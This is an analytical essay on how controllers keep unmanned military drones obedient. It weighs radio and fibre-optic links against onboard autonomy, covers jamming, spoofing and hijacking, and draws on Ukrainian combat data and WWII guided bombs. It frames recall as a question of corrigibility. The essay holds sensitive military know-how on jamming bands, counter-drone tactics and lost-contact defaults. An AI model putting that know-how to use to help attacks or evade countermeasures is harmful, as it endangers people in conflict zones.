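# Remote Control and Onboard Autonomy in Keeping Unmanned Forces Obedient

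## How orders reach an unmanned force and how they can fail to

An unmanned force consists of machines, such as drones, ground robots and crewless boats, that do the work of soldiers with nobody aboard. Its controller, the person or body whose orders the machines should follow, gives those orders from a distance. The controller can keep a link to the machine by radio, satellite, mobile network or cable and steer it throughout. Or the controller can load instructions and software before launch and let the machine navigate, choose targets or act without outside help, which is called onboard autonomy. A link allows recall, meaning an order that stops or redirects a machine already on its mission, but an enemy can block, break or take over the link. Autonomy gives the enemy less to attack, but a controller who changes their mind after launch may have no way to tell the machine.

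Most real systems combine remote control with onboard autonomy, and the mix matters outside combat too. Soldiers who lose contact with headquarters can judge whether an order still makes sense, and soldiers in contact can refuse one. A ruler who replaces them with machines no longer faces refusal but also loses their judgment, and then depends on whatever link carries orders to the machines.

### One order from start to finish

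A strike by an FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft whose pilot watches the feed from its camera, starts with someone deciding to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, counts three to six people behind each such strike in Ukraine. They include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and interference readings, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision to attack.

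The system then needs some proof that the order comes from a person entitled to give it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a targeting system called VGI-9 that requires a PIN before each mission, so that an enemy who captures a drone cannot use its targeting function. The pilot then sends commands by radio, and the drone carries them out and sends back video. Without that video, the pilot can still send commands but has to guess their effect. The signal can lag by two or three seconds.

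Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, so that a valid order from an authorised sender never reaches the drone. It can also block the video the drone sends back, or the satellite signals the drone uses to work out its position. Hills and the curvature of the Earth interrupt radio signals too, without any enemy action.

In spoofing, an attacker sends false signals, usually for navigation, that the machine accepts as real. The controller's order may arrive intact, and the machine may carry it out exactly but in the wrong place. Its position reports then repeat the error, so the controller may not notice.

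In a hijacking, an outsider takes over command, and transmission, execution and reporting can all work perfectly while serving the wrong person. The first American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), called this "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" and told designers to guard against it. A PIN entered on the ground is not enough if the receiver will later accept commands from any transmitter that sends the right pattern. Even a strong check on every message establishes only that the sender holds the key, which could be in the hands of a thief or a colonel who has just taken over the headquarters.

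Controlling a drone through a cable keeps radio noise out and makes false commands much harder to insert. If the cable snaps, orders and video stop together, and nobody can repair it in flight. The drone then stays cut off unless it also carries a radio, whereas a jammed drone may regain its link once it leaves the noisy area.

When a machine's link fails, what it does next depends on its lost-contact default, the behaviour that its designer or operator has set for that situation. A fail-safe default makes the machine stop, return or become harmless. A fail-deadly default makes it continue an attack or begin one. Many machines have no useful default. CSIS notes that without the link, most current systems "become scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course." VGI-9 is an intermediate case. Its pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed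 zone, in the hope of regaining contact on the far side. The CSIS study of Ukraine calls this a fail-safe because it saves the drone from crashing. That is a narrower meaning than the one above, since an armed drone keeps flying towards the enemy.

No default response to disrupted communications satisfies everyone. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current American text found in searches of the public record, counts jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of "failure". It adds that designers should not minimize the risk of unintended attacks by building weapons that never attack. A drone that shuts down whenever it meets interference is safe, but an enemy can disable it by jamming.

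### What the controller can hand over

"Autonomy" can mean delegating any of several separate tasks to a machine. A controller may delegate only navigation, so that the machine can find its way after losing satellite signals. Delegating target choice goes further, because software then chooses which object in view to hit. The controller may also delegate the decision to attack, which is whether to use force against that object at that moment.

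Real weapons divide these functions in odd ways. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia. People picked the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their own course after losing the radio signal. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and attack enemy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, so its users delegate all three functions within one narrow class of target. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but an operator must still approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. That requirement is a rule about how the drone is used, and an owner can change such a rule far more quickly than the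 machine itself.

The American directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who chooses the targets. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further help from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may still track and rank those targets, time the shot, and provide terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank or a general class of targets does not. The directive's glossary states this exclusion explicitly, although Just Security treats it as something the directive's examples only suggest.

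Writers on the subject also classify weapons by the human's place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person vetoes the action. With the human out of the loop, it acts without approval and cannot be vetoed. These arrangements can look alike while communications work, but they differ when the link breaks. A weapon that needs approval will not act without contact, whereas a supervised weapon will carry on unsupervised unless its default stops it. The 2012 directive addressed part of this problem by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be unable, after losing communications, to choose and attack targets that no authorised person had already selected.

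An article in War on the Rocks objects that the loop vocabulary implies continuous human oversight, which "even existing conventional weapon systems do not have", and prefers to speak of human judgment before launch. American policy also avoids the phrase "human in the loop"; CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out its absence before the 2023 revision. The objection is fair to a point, since nobody supervises an artillery shell after firing it. But a shell lands soon after firing and does not choose its target on arrival, whereas a drone may search for a long time before choosing one, and the longer it searches, the less a single judgment at launch can cover.

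### Two meanings of obedience

Just Security tests the Pentagon's definitions with a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a scout aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether hunting them one by one still carries out the commander's choice, or who would answer for it if the hunt went wrong. A ceasefire ten minutes after launch would add another problem, because the commander would want the drones back while they still had an order to attack.

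If the swarm attacks because the commander's new order never reached it, it has followed the last order it received but not the newest genuine order issued. Obedience could mean following either one. The two meanings give different answers only when the controller's wishes change and the new order cannot get through. From here on, obedience means doing what the rightful controller wants now, since that is presumably what a ruler or commander wants from an obedient force.

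A communications link helps an unmanned machine obey its newest order by delivering orders after launch. But a machine that readily replaces its old instructions must distinguish real orders from forged ones every time, and an enemy can keep trying to deceive it throughout the flight. Onboard autonomy helps the machine obey the last order it received. If it accepts nothing after launch, an enemy cannot redirect it, but its owner cannot either. Protecting the machine from outside interference therefore conflicts with keeping it open to correction, at least until it can tell who sent an order. The same difficulty recurs throughout the theory of corrigibility, a system's readiness to let its rightful controllers correct it, change it or shut it down.

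Human armies have a partial solution for when orders cannot get through. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and desired end of an operation and leaves the method to subordinates, who use that statement as a guide when no further orders come. A lieutenant cut off from headquarters can ask what the commander would want in the new circumstances, and may depart from the last order out of loyalty to the commander after concluding that it no longer serves its purpose.

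Hepworth and colleagues want to apply some of this to machines. They argue that the popular standard of "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and supervisors who manage every move, and that people should increasingly command such systems instead of controlling them. Yet when they ask whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, their answer for several of them is "yes and no." Knowing when to stop is difficult for a machine because it has to recognize that its controller would now prefer no attack. That takes knowledge of the controller, not just the skill at the task needed to find a new route to the same target. If the controller's wishes have changed since the last order, a machine without that knowledge follows whatever somebody set before launch.

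### Time without recall

The size of that gap can be measured, at least roughly. Time without recall is the distance that a machine flies after the last moment at which an order could reach it, divided by its speed:

time without recall = distance flown after the last possible order ÷ speed

CSIS found that the software on Ukrainian drones once locked on to targets from about 300 metres, but that an average of one kilometre had since become normal in combat and two kilometres was possible in good conditions. A drone that flew at 100 kilometres an hour and accepted no orders after lock-on would be impossible to recall for about 11 seconds if it locked on from 300 metres, 36 seconds from one kilometre, and 72 seconds from two kilometres.

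The relevant distance is the distance flown, which can be longer than the distance to the target at lock-on. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour chases a truck driving directly away at 64, it gains on the truck at only 36 kilometres an hour. It then needs 100 seconds to close a one-kilometre gap and flies nearly 2.8 kilometres. A weapon that circles over an area while it searches may be impossible to recall for a very long time, even though it stays close to that area.

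A drone can sometimes still receive orders after lock-on. A VGI-9 pilot who still has a signal can nudge the drone during its final approach, for instance to hit a thinner part of a tank's armour. For obedience, the more important question is whether the pilot can also call off the attack. Even with a perfect link, a three-second delay means that a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers another 83 metres before it can react.

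The measure starts at the last possible order and ignores how old the information behind that order was. The tanks in Just Security's example had already had twenty minutes to move. How much a delay matters also depends on what can change during it. Half a minute is long enough for a child to walk into the street but usually too short for a ceasefire to take effect.

### Radio bombs, wires and the V-1

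The choice between steering a weapon after release and leaving it uncontrolled is older than the drone. In August 1943 German bombers in the Bay of Biscay attacked Allied escort ships with the Hs 293, a small winged bomb that a man in the launching aircraft steered by radio while watching a light in its tail. C.I.C. (1945), a magazine of the US Navy's Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, gave the bomb's speed as 325 knots and its release point as three to five miles from the target. A heavier armour-piercing weapon, the Fritz X, used the same control equipment. During the landings at Salerno in Italy that September, the Allies estimated that nearly half the guided bombs hit or did damage with a near miss.

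The Allies guessed that this accuracy depended on a radio link, but at first they guessed the wrong frequencies. C.I.C. wrote that their early jamming "seemed to improve morale without affecting the accuracy of the missiles." Two American destroyer escorts, the Frederick C. Davis and the Herbert C. Jones, went to the Mediterranean to listen for the signals and recorded them during convoy attacks in November. Their crews reported that several bombs went out of control when the jammers came on. This work came too late for the troopship Rohna, which an Hs 293 sank that same month, killing 1,045 American servicemen and 134 others, according to *German Guided Bombs Part 4*, a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing that draws mainly on Martin Bollinger's book *Warriors and Wizards*.

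A bomb released five miles out at 325 knots reached its target in about 48 seconds, and jammer operators trained to find and block its control signal within 15 seconds. If they succeeded, the German operator could no longer steer the bomb for roughly the last half-minute, but it kept falling and could still hit people below.

Allied engineers then went beyond jamming and built a transmitter to hijack the bombs. Having worked out the control scheme, they designed it to detect a bomb's signal, tune itself to match and steer the bomb into the sea. They had the design within a year of the weapon's first use, although Naval Gazing does not mention any bomb that it diverted.

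The effect of the jamming is less certain than the story suggests. A Washington Times (2010) review of Bollinger's book describes the German systems as "completely defeated" within a year. The Naval Historical Society of Australia is more cautious, reporting that at the Anzio landings of early 1944 countermeasures reduced the missiles' effect without fully defeating them, and that the equipment on one of three jamming ships did not work against the bombs. C.I.C. reported that no American warship was hit by a guided bomb at Anzio, which may well be true, but guided bombs sank the British destroyer Janus and the cruiser Spartan there. By the landings in southern France in August 1944, more than sixty ships carried jammers, and about twenty bombs scored one hit. The bombs seem to have been far less effective than at Salerno, but by then Allied fighters had also made attacks very dangerous for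 bombers, which could not dodge while guiding a bomb, and Allied aircraft had raided one of their staging airfields. The records do not show how much each of these contributed, and secrecy at the time hid what had sunk some of the ships.

German engineers also countered jamming by replacing radio links with wire. They developed a kit that swapped the transmitter in the aircraft and the receiver in the bomb for wired equivalents, with reels on both that could unwind up to 12 kilometres of wire. They also designed the X-4, a wire-guided missile for use against bombers, but it never entered service. After the war, armies widely adopted wire guidance for anti-tank missiles, whose short range makes the length of the wire only a minor problem. Fibre-optic drones now use a similar method, unwinding a thin glass cable as they fly.

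The V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 rocket did not use radio control, so, as C.I.C. noted, there was no link to jam. This also meant that the Germans could not recall a V-1 at any point after it left its ramp.

### The evidence and its weak points

Most evidence on this tradeoff comes from people with other aims, such as winning a war or selling drones. Combat reports describe performance against a real enemy, but they come from interested parties. The CSIS study of Ukraine relies on dozens of interviews with military officials and with manufacturers, who have reason to favor their own products. Nobody can repeat a battle without jamming to measure its effect. Basic facts also remain unsettled. *Defining Autonomy* states that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia's V2U comes closest. A few pages later, it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous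 systems. Just Security's account of the V2U relies on Ukrainian intelligence.

Accidents and captures leave wreckage, which is harder to embellish than an interview. But a drone that loses contact and flies home without incident doesn't make the news. The known cases therefore show what can happen but provide very little evidence of how often it does. Cases from policing and occupation are similarly skewed towards dramatic events.

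Trials can supply the missing comparison, since the organisers can run the same machine with and without a link. The organisers also choose the ground, the day and the strength of the jamming. An opponent in a trial seldom gets anything close to the nearly nine months the Allies had to study captured equipment between Salerno and Normandy.

Weapons rules record what a government says should happen, but they don't show whether the rules have any effect in practice. Before the American directive was revised in 2023, FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that no part of the department had yet triggered its full review of an autonomous weapon, as confirmed by Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the directive. After the revision, the department would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After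 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). An outsider cannot tell from this whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

Formal models assume that these problems do not arise. Researchers can use such models to prove that a machine with certain beliefs and goals will accept a shutdown order, or that a ruler who gives up the power of recall makes a threat more credible. The proofs hold for the machine in the model. If the model assumes that the machine knows its rightful controller, the proof does not cover a hijacking, in which an attacker tries to make that assumption false.

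## Combat evidence on jamming and fibre-optic control

Both armies in Ukraine fly enormous numbers of small drones and try to jam each other's, so the war has tested remote control more severely than any organised trial could. Pilots seldom publish their failures, but Jajcay (2025) tallied his team's in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, using statistics he kept on its sorties. He is a former Slovak officer who served on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, for six months in 2024 and 2025.

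### What jamming did to radio links

The team's drones reached the right target, hit it and exploded in 43% of sorties. Enemy jamming brought down 31%. Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning caused about another 3% to fail, and interference from other drones on the same frequency caused at least 3% more. In about 10% of sorties, the drone hit its target but the warhead failed to go off. Jamming and interference therefore caused about 37 of the 57 failures in every 100 sorties.

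The 63 sorties in 100 that escaped radio noise produced all 43 hits, a success rate of 68%. If an unjammable link had let the other drones do equally well, the team would have hit its target about two times in three. That estimate is probably too high, because an enemy tends to put jammers around things that it also protects in other ways. Some of the losses were also avoidable, because Jajcay's superiors occasionally insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on.

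In another respect, the tally understates the problem because it counts only missions that were launched. The team turned down requests when weather, technical faults or interference ruled out a strike. When Jajcay includes those requests, he puts the success rate at 20 to 30%, which implies that the team declined between three in ten and just over half of all requests. He does not break down the reasons, so the share declined because of jamming is unknown.

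Radio links also fail without jamming. Jajcay's pilots sat up to ten kilometres from their targets and often lost the signal as a drone descended behind a building or hill. Sometimes they flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and let momentum carry it in, with nobody in control for the last stretch. As many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies, which limited how many drones could fly at once. A team could wait half an hour for a free frequency.

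This evidence comes from one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting, flying cheap drones with unencrypted analogue radios, and it is already out of date. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* traces what changed, drawing on 38 interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and engineers and with Australian specialists. In 2023 most FPV links used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and newer models sent digital video and hopped between frequencies. Jammers along the front could not cover that whole range. Radio-controlled drones remain in wide use, and the share that jamming brings down in late 2026 could be well above or below 31%.

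### A link made of glass

A fibre-optic drone carries a reel of glass fibre in a tube under its body. The fibre is about as thick as a human hair, and its other end stays attached to the pilot's control station. Pulses of light carry commands to the drone and video back to the pilot.

Jamming cannot disrupt the fibre-optic link because the drone receives its orders without an antenna, and radio noise does not interfere with the light in the fibre. The drone is also hard to detect by listening for its signals because, according to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*, its onboard electronics give off only extremely weak ones.

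The cable also keeps the video clear where radio signals fade. One soldier told Molloy about flying a drone down hallways and stairwells into basements, where a radio-controlled drone would lose contact almost immediately.

A fibre-optic cable lets the controller send orders to the drone until impact. Time without recall falls almost to zero, since light crosses 50 kilometres of glass in about a quarter of a millisecond and the camera and electronics cause the remaining delay. The advantage is greatest in an ambush, where the pilot lands the drone beside a road, watches through its camera, sometimes for hours, and takes off when a vehicle comes past. If a ceasefire began during the wait, someone could tell the pilot, who could leave the drone on the ground.

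The pilot of a fibre-optic drone can call off an attack but often cannot recall the drone to base like an aircraft, because a drone that doubles back or circles can tangle its own cable. Jajcay, who never flew a fibre-optic drone himself, heard this from other operators. The pilot also loses the ability to call off the attack if the fibre breaks. In UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?*, a Ukrainian platoon commander passed on accounts of drones that fell, and sometimes exploded, when their fibre broke, though he had not seen this himself.

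### The Kursk case

Accounts differ on who first flew such a drone in this war. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company built one in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026) dates the first Russian use to 2023. The first documented Russian example Molloy found is from 7 March 2024, when Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, identified one.

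Large-scale use of fibre-optic drones began after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Sutea (2026) explains in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* that the ground they took depended on a single supply route, from the Ukrainian city of Sumy to the Russian town of Sudzha. Russian pilots could watch that route instead of searching for targets, and the jammers on Ukrainian vehicles had no effect on drones controlled by cable. "Our logistics just collapsed," a Ukrainian medic recalled. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025 after seven months, having lost 25% more vehicles in Kursk than Russia had, a ratio that Sutea calls unprecedented.

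Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* dates the turning point to spring 2025, when Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, damaged or destroyed hundreds of trucks and other vehicles within a few weeks.

Fibre-optic control was one of several changes in Kursk. Soldiers who spoke to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) also described constant glide bombs and repeated infantry assaults, and Russia had brought in North Korean troops. Nobody can say how the battle would have gone if Russia had used the same bombs and infantry but only radio-controlled drones. Sutea therefore writes cautiously that the drones "helped render" the Ukrainian position unsustainable.

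Much of the evidence for fibre-optic drones' role in the fighting comes from strike videos that Russian war bloggers chose to publish. The governor of Russia's Novgorod region claimed that the drones had destroyed more than $300 million worth of NATO-supplied equipment, but CEPA noted that the Russian report of this claim offered no evidence.

The same campaign also showed the cable's weaknesses. In the wooded parts of Kursk, pilots had to fly slowly to keep the fibre off the trees, and one of Molloy's interviewees had seen a lot of footage of Ukrainian soldiers spotting the drones and shooting them down with shotguns. Kursk is strong evidence that a cable can restore control where jamming has cut it off. But a single exposed road within reach of the pilots was close to an ideal setting, so the results are weaker evidence of how cable-controlled drones would perform on a broad front with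 many roads.

### From Kursk to mass supply

Russia copied the Kursk tactics elsewhere. In August 2025, Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* quoted Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as conceding that Russia led in the number and range of fibre-optic drones. These drones have also spread beyond Ukraine, to Hezbollah in Lebanon and to combatants in the Sahel.

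Ukraine then expanded its own supply quickly. Its defence ministry said the armed forces received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through the Defense Procurement Agency in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). By April 2026, in under four months, they had received about 344,000 more, over 92% of the 2025 total. The monthly rate rose from about 31,000 to at least 86,000.

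Even so, cable was far from the norm in 2025. Molloy puts Ukraine's average drone consumption that year at more than 200,000 a month, so the agency's fibre-optic deliveries equalled about 15% of it. Fibre-optic drones that units and volunteers bought themselves would raise that share. The ministry's figures cover deliveries, so they do not show how many drones flew or hit anything.

Estimates of the share of drone flights that use fibre-optic cable vary widely. In October 2025 the platoon commander who spoke to UNITED24 Media estimated 20 to 30% of Russian sorties in his area near Kharkiv, and said that other units saw more than 50%. A spokeswoman for a brigade near Kostiantynivka guessed half or slightly less. In 2026 the founder of the Ukrainian analysis group Frontelligence Insight, known as Tatarigami, estimated that 60% of Russian FPV drones in certain key sectors used fibre. *20% to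 70%* (Vivdych, September 2026) reported that fibre-optic models made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. In May, however, the Ukrainian soldier Dimko Zhluktenko had written that fibre was still in use "although not as much as it used to be."

These statements may all be true of the places and units they describe. But commanders have good reason to send scarce cable to the sectors with the heaviest jamming and the most valuable roads, so the sectors that attract attention probably have more of it than the front as a whole. Reporters can easily overlook this difference. The Euromaidan Press article opens by stating that most Russian FPV drones now use fibre, but Tatarigami's 60% estimate in the same article applies only to key sectors.

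The supply of fibre offers a rough check. According to the same article, Russia launches 10,000 FPV drones a day. If 60% of them, along the whole front, each carried 15 kilometres of fibre, Russia would need about 2.7 million kilometres a month. Chinese exports of fibre-optic cable to Russia peaked at about 717,500 kilometres in November 2025, according to 404 Media, and Russia's only fibre plant had stopped work by then. That month's exports would cover roughly a quarter of the amount needed.

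The check is weak, though, because the published fibre figures conflict. 404 Media also puts the two countries' combined consumption at 50 to 60 million kilometres a year, far more than such exports could support. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* reported that Russia had secured 37 million miles of cable, which would be more than enough.

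### Who counts the hits

Success rates are harder to trust than delivery figures. According to The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare* (2026), Viktor Zubenko, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone company Technohawk, claimed that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 80% of the time and Russian drones only 25%. He has an interest in the Ukrainian figure being high, and he has no obvious way of knowing the Russian one because he would need a count of Russian misses. A few months earlier, the platoon commander near Kharkiv had judged Ukrainian fibre-optic drones noticeably worse than Russian ones.

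Strike videos have a different bias because armies and bloggers publish hits. Jajcay, who took part in ordinary missions, called the spectacular strikes in such videos "rare exceptions". Most of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit. Fewer than 10% of missions were precision strikes that only an FPV drone could have made.

Counting posted videos may also overstate the share of successful strikes made by fibre-optic drones. A fibre-optic drone sends a clear picture until it hits, whereas a radio drone's picture often breaks up near the ground, so a successful fibre-optic strike is more likely to leave footage worth posting.

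The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, calls its dataset of Russian FPV strikes on civilian targets an illustrative sample because many strikes may have gone unreported or failed to meet its verification standard.

### Distance, weight and price

A fibre-optic drone can fly only as far as its cable allows. Molloy found that in January 2026 fibre-optic FPV drones on both sides typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres, with later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres and of up to 65 for some Russian models. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reported in November that a Chinese firm was selling 100-kilometre reels on the Russian market. A drone may not be able to carry such a reel that far with a useful warhead, because a longer fibre is heavier and leaves less capacity for explosives.

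Fibre-optic control can reach further when a fixed-wing drone carries the reel. On 19 November 2026 Beskrestnov warned that Russia had stepped up its use of fibre-optic Molniya drones, cheap fixed-wing aircraft with a range of up to 30 kilometres, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). Cables are still far too short for attack drones that fly hundreds of kilometres to their targets.

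The weight also makes fibre-optic drones slower and less agile, and soldiers told CEPA that the drones take longer to prepare. Trees and other obstacles can snag the fibre. Used fibre lies across roads and fields and wraps around the wheels of passing vehicles.

Fibre-optic drones cost more than radio-controlled ones, and the price of fibre has risen. Jajcay wrote in 2025 that a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model of similar range. According to The Insider, Chinese telecom fibre rose from 16 yuan ($2.34) a kilometre in early 2025 to 40 yuan ($5.84) in January 2026. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports a steeper increase for drone makers, from about $4 or $5 a kilometre to $20 and sometimes $30. Zhluktenko wrote in May that a 50-kilometre spool had gone from $300 to $2,500. At that price,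 the spool alone would cost five times as much as the materiel used in one of Jajcay's radio-controlled sorties, which was about $500. In November 2026 a Ukrainian defence firm reported a tenfold rise. The figures probably differ in part because some are for bare fibre and others for finished spools.

Data centres, as well as war, have contributed to the fibre shortage. Their demand for fibre grew by about 76% in 2025, and major Chinese manufacturers had booked orders into early 2027, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Data centers and drone warfare*. Ukraine's defence ministry responded by letting suppliers adjust contract prices to the cost of fibre, which kept deliveries steady but raised the army's cost per drone.

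Better cable would not remove the need for pilots. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cover 20 kilometres, and its pilot can do nothing else in that time. In an ambush, one drone can occupy a pilot for hours. Jajcay's pilots also relied on a navigator. If Russia launches 10,000 FPV drones a day and each pilot manages ten flights, it needs 1,000 pilots every day, before counting navigators or anyone else. The cable secures the link between pilot and drone, but a ruler who wants machines because soldiers can refuse orders would still depend on thousands of people who could refuse to fly.

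### Defence without jamming

Since defenders cannot jam a fibre-optic link, they try to stop the drone, cut the fibre or reach the operators. A spokeswoman for Ukraine's 93rd Brigade told UNITED24 Media that her unit hung nets over positions and roads, put two shooters with shotguns on each pickup and sent patrols along the drones' usual routes. Russian pilots tended to avoid areas where they saw the patrols. But the nets burn, and drones waiting in ambush can hide under them. Soldiers also travelled more by day, or walked, because drone pilots paid less attention to people on foot. Some units have tried barriers that break the fibre, but in late 2025 these were still improvised and uncommon.

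These measures can save lives, but they do not restore the defender's earlier ability to bring down many drones at once by jamming, at little cost per drone. A shotgun team has to engage drones one at a time.

Attacking the pilots may be more effective. The fibre can reveal their location. According to CEPA, a Ukrainian unit once followed cables back to a Russian drone base and struck it. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes a wider Russian effort, visible by August 2025, to find Ukrainian pilots, command posts and jamming stations and hit them with artillery, glide bombs and fibre-optic drones. The aim was to push the pilots back from the front and so reduce how far their drones could reach. Watling worked for RUSI, a British defence institute, and had unusually good access to Ukrainian brigades and their data, but he withheld unit names and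 some numbers, so outsiders cannot check the scale.

Fibre-optic drones can also clear the way for radio-controlled ones. Asked about them, one soldier told Molloy that his side often sent one drone ahead to destroy a jamming station so that the rest could follow. A few fibre-optic drones can thus let many cheaper radio-controlled ones fly, at least until the enemy brings up another jammer.

Defenders can also disrupt the fibre supply. Ukrainian strikes in April and May 2025 halted Russia's only optical-fibre plant, in Saransk, and Russia has since depended on China for fibre. Tatarigami wants sanctions on the whole supply chain, including the makers of reels and production equipment. An army may therefore lose its jam-proof link if a foreign supplier stops selling.

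### The pull towards other links and autonomy

As cable grew scarcer, both sides looked for other ways to keep a person in control. In January 2026 Russian forces fitted drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX, and struck vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front. Satellite control removed the cable's limit on distance, but it also allowed a private company to disconnect the drones, and SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February. Later that month, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) judged that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit supply lines at long range.

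Roy Gardiner, a weapons researcher, pointed out to 404 Media that Ukraine kept its access to Starlink and expanded its use on attack drones, and that a Starlink terminal now costs less than the longest reels of fibre. He also expects the fibre shortage to speed up the move to drones with at least partial autonomy. The most common form is terminal guidance, in which the operator gives up some control near the target so that the drone can finish its attack without a link.

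## Combat evidence on drones that finish the attack themselves

Ukrainian soldiers call terminal guidance "last-mile navigation." It usually comes as a separate module, consisting of a small computer and sometimes a camera, that manufacturers can fit to an ordinary FPV drone.

### The handover from pilot to software

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS how its module works. The pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then followed the truck from frame to frame, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline. All three ran on board, so the drone could carry on if the link dropped.

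This works well against one kind of Russian jamming, in which small jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position with a bubble of noise about 200 to 300 metres in radius. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away no longer needs the jammed signal by the time it enters the bubble.

Russia also jams much larger areas, where the pilot may lose the video feed before finding anything to lock on to. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to stay in contact with drones after launch. Terminal guidance shortens how long a drone needs a link, but a person still has to see the target first.

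Some long-range drones use autonomy mainly en route rather than in the final approach. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian attack drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries, can fly itself for parts of its route. Such drones often follow more than 1,000 waypoints and compare camera images with stored satellite and terrain data, which gets them through a 60-kilometre belt of jamming along the border. But the Lyutyi's final approach is mainly manual, even when the target is over 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the operators stay in contact with the drone. If the operators have a working link at that stage, they could call off the attack in its last minutes, when the pilot of a terminally guided FPV drone gives up that option.

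### The jump from 10–20% to 70–80%

CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Ukrainian forces could often achieve an objective with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Several interviewees from different companies and military organisations agreed on the percentages.

The number of drones per target adds little to the percentages, because it is nearly the same claim in another form. A unit needs nine drones on average for each success if one in nine succeeds, and about 1.3 if three in four do.

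The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting point. CSIS summarises it as a three- to fourfold gain, although its own ranges give a gain of 3.5 to eight times. In the same study, pilots put the usual success rate of small, cheap FPV drones at 10 to 15% and that of highly skilled operators at 30 to 50%. For those skilled operators, reaching 70 to 80% would be a gain of 1.4 to 2.7 times. Jajcay's team, at 43%, is in that group.

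Terminal guidance may therefore help weak pilots far more than good ones, which would still matter a great deal to an army short of good pilots. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, whereas manual FPV flying takes long practice.

The study also uses a loose definition of a hit. Ukrainian forces expected the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", meaning it would probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily a weak point. Jajcay counted a success only when the drone hit the right target and exploded. About 19% of his team's drones that reached their targets failed to explode. With warheads like those, perfect guidance would have produced a success rate of 81% by his standard, so a rate of 80% would require almost no failures from technical faults, bad weather or soldiers with shotguns. Either the warheads in the CSIS figures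 were much better or, more likely, the interviewees used an easier standard for success.

CSIS did not publish the number of sorties behind the percentages, and its interviewees make or use the systems. No one flew guided and unguided drones at the same targets in the same conditions. Soldiers with only a few guided drones would sensibly save them for large targets in plain view, where the software works best, and that choice alone would raise the success rate.

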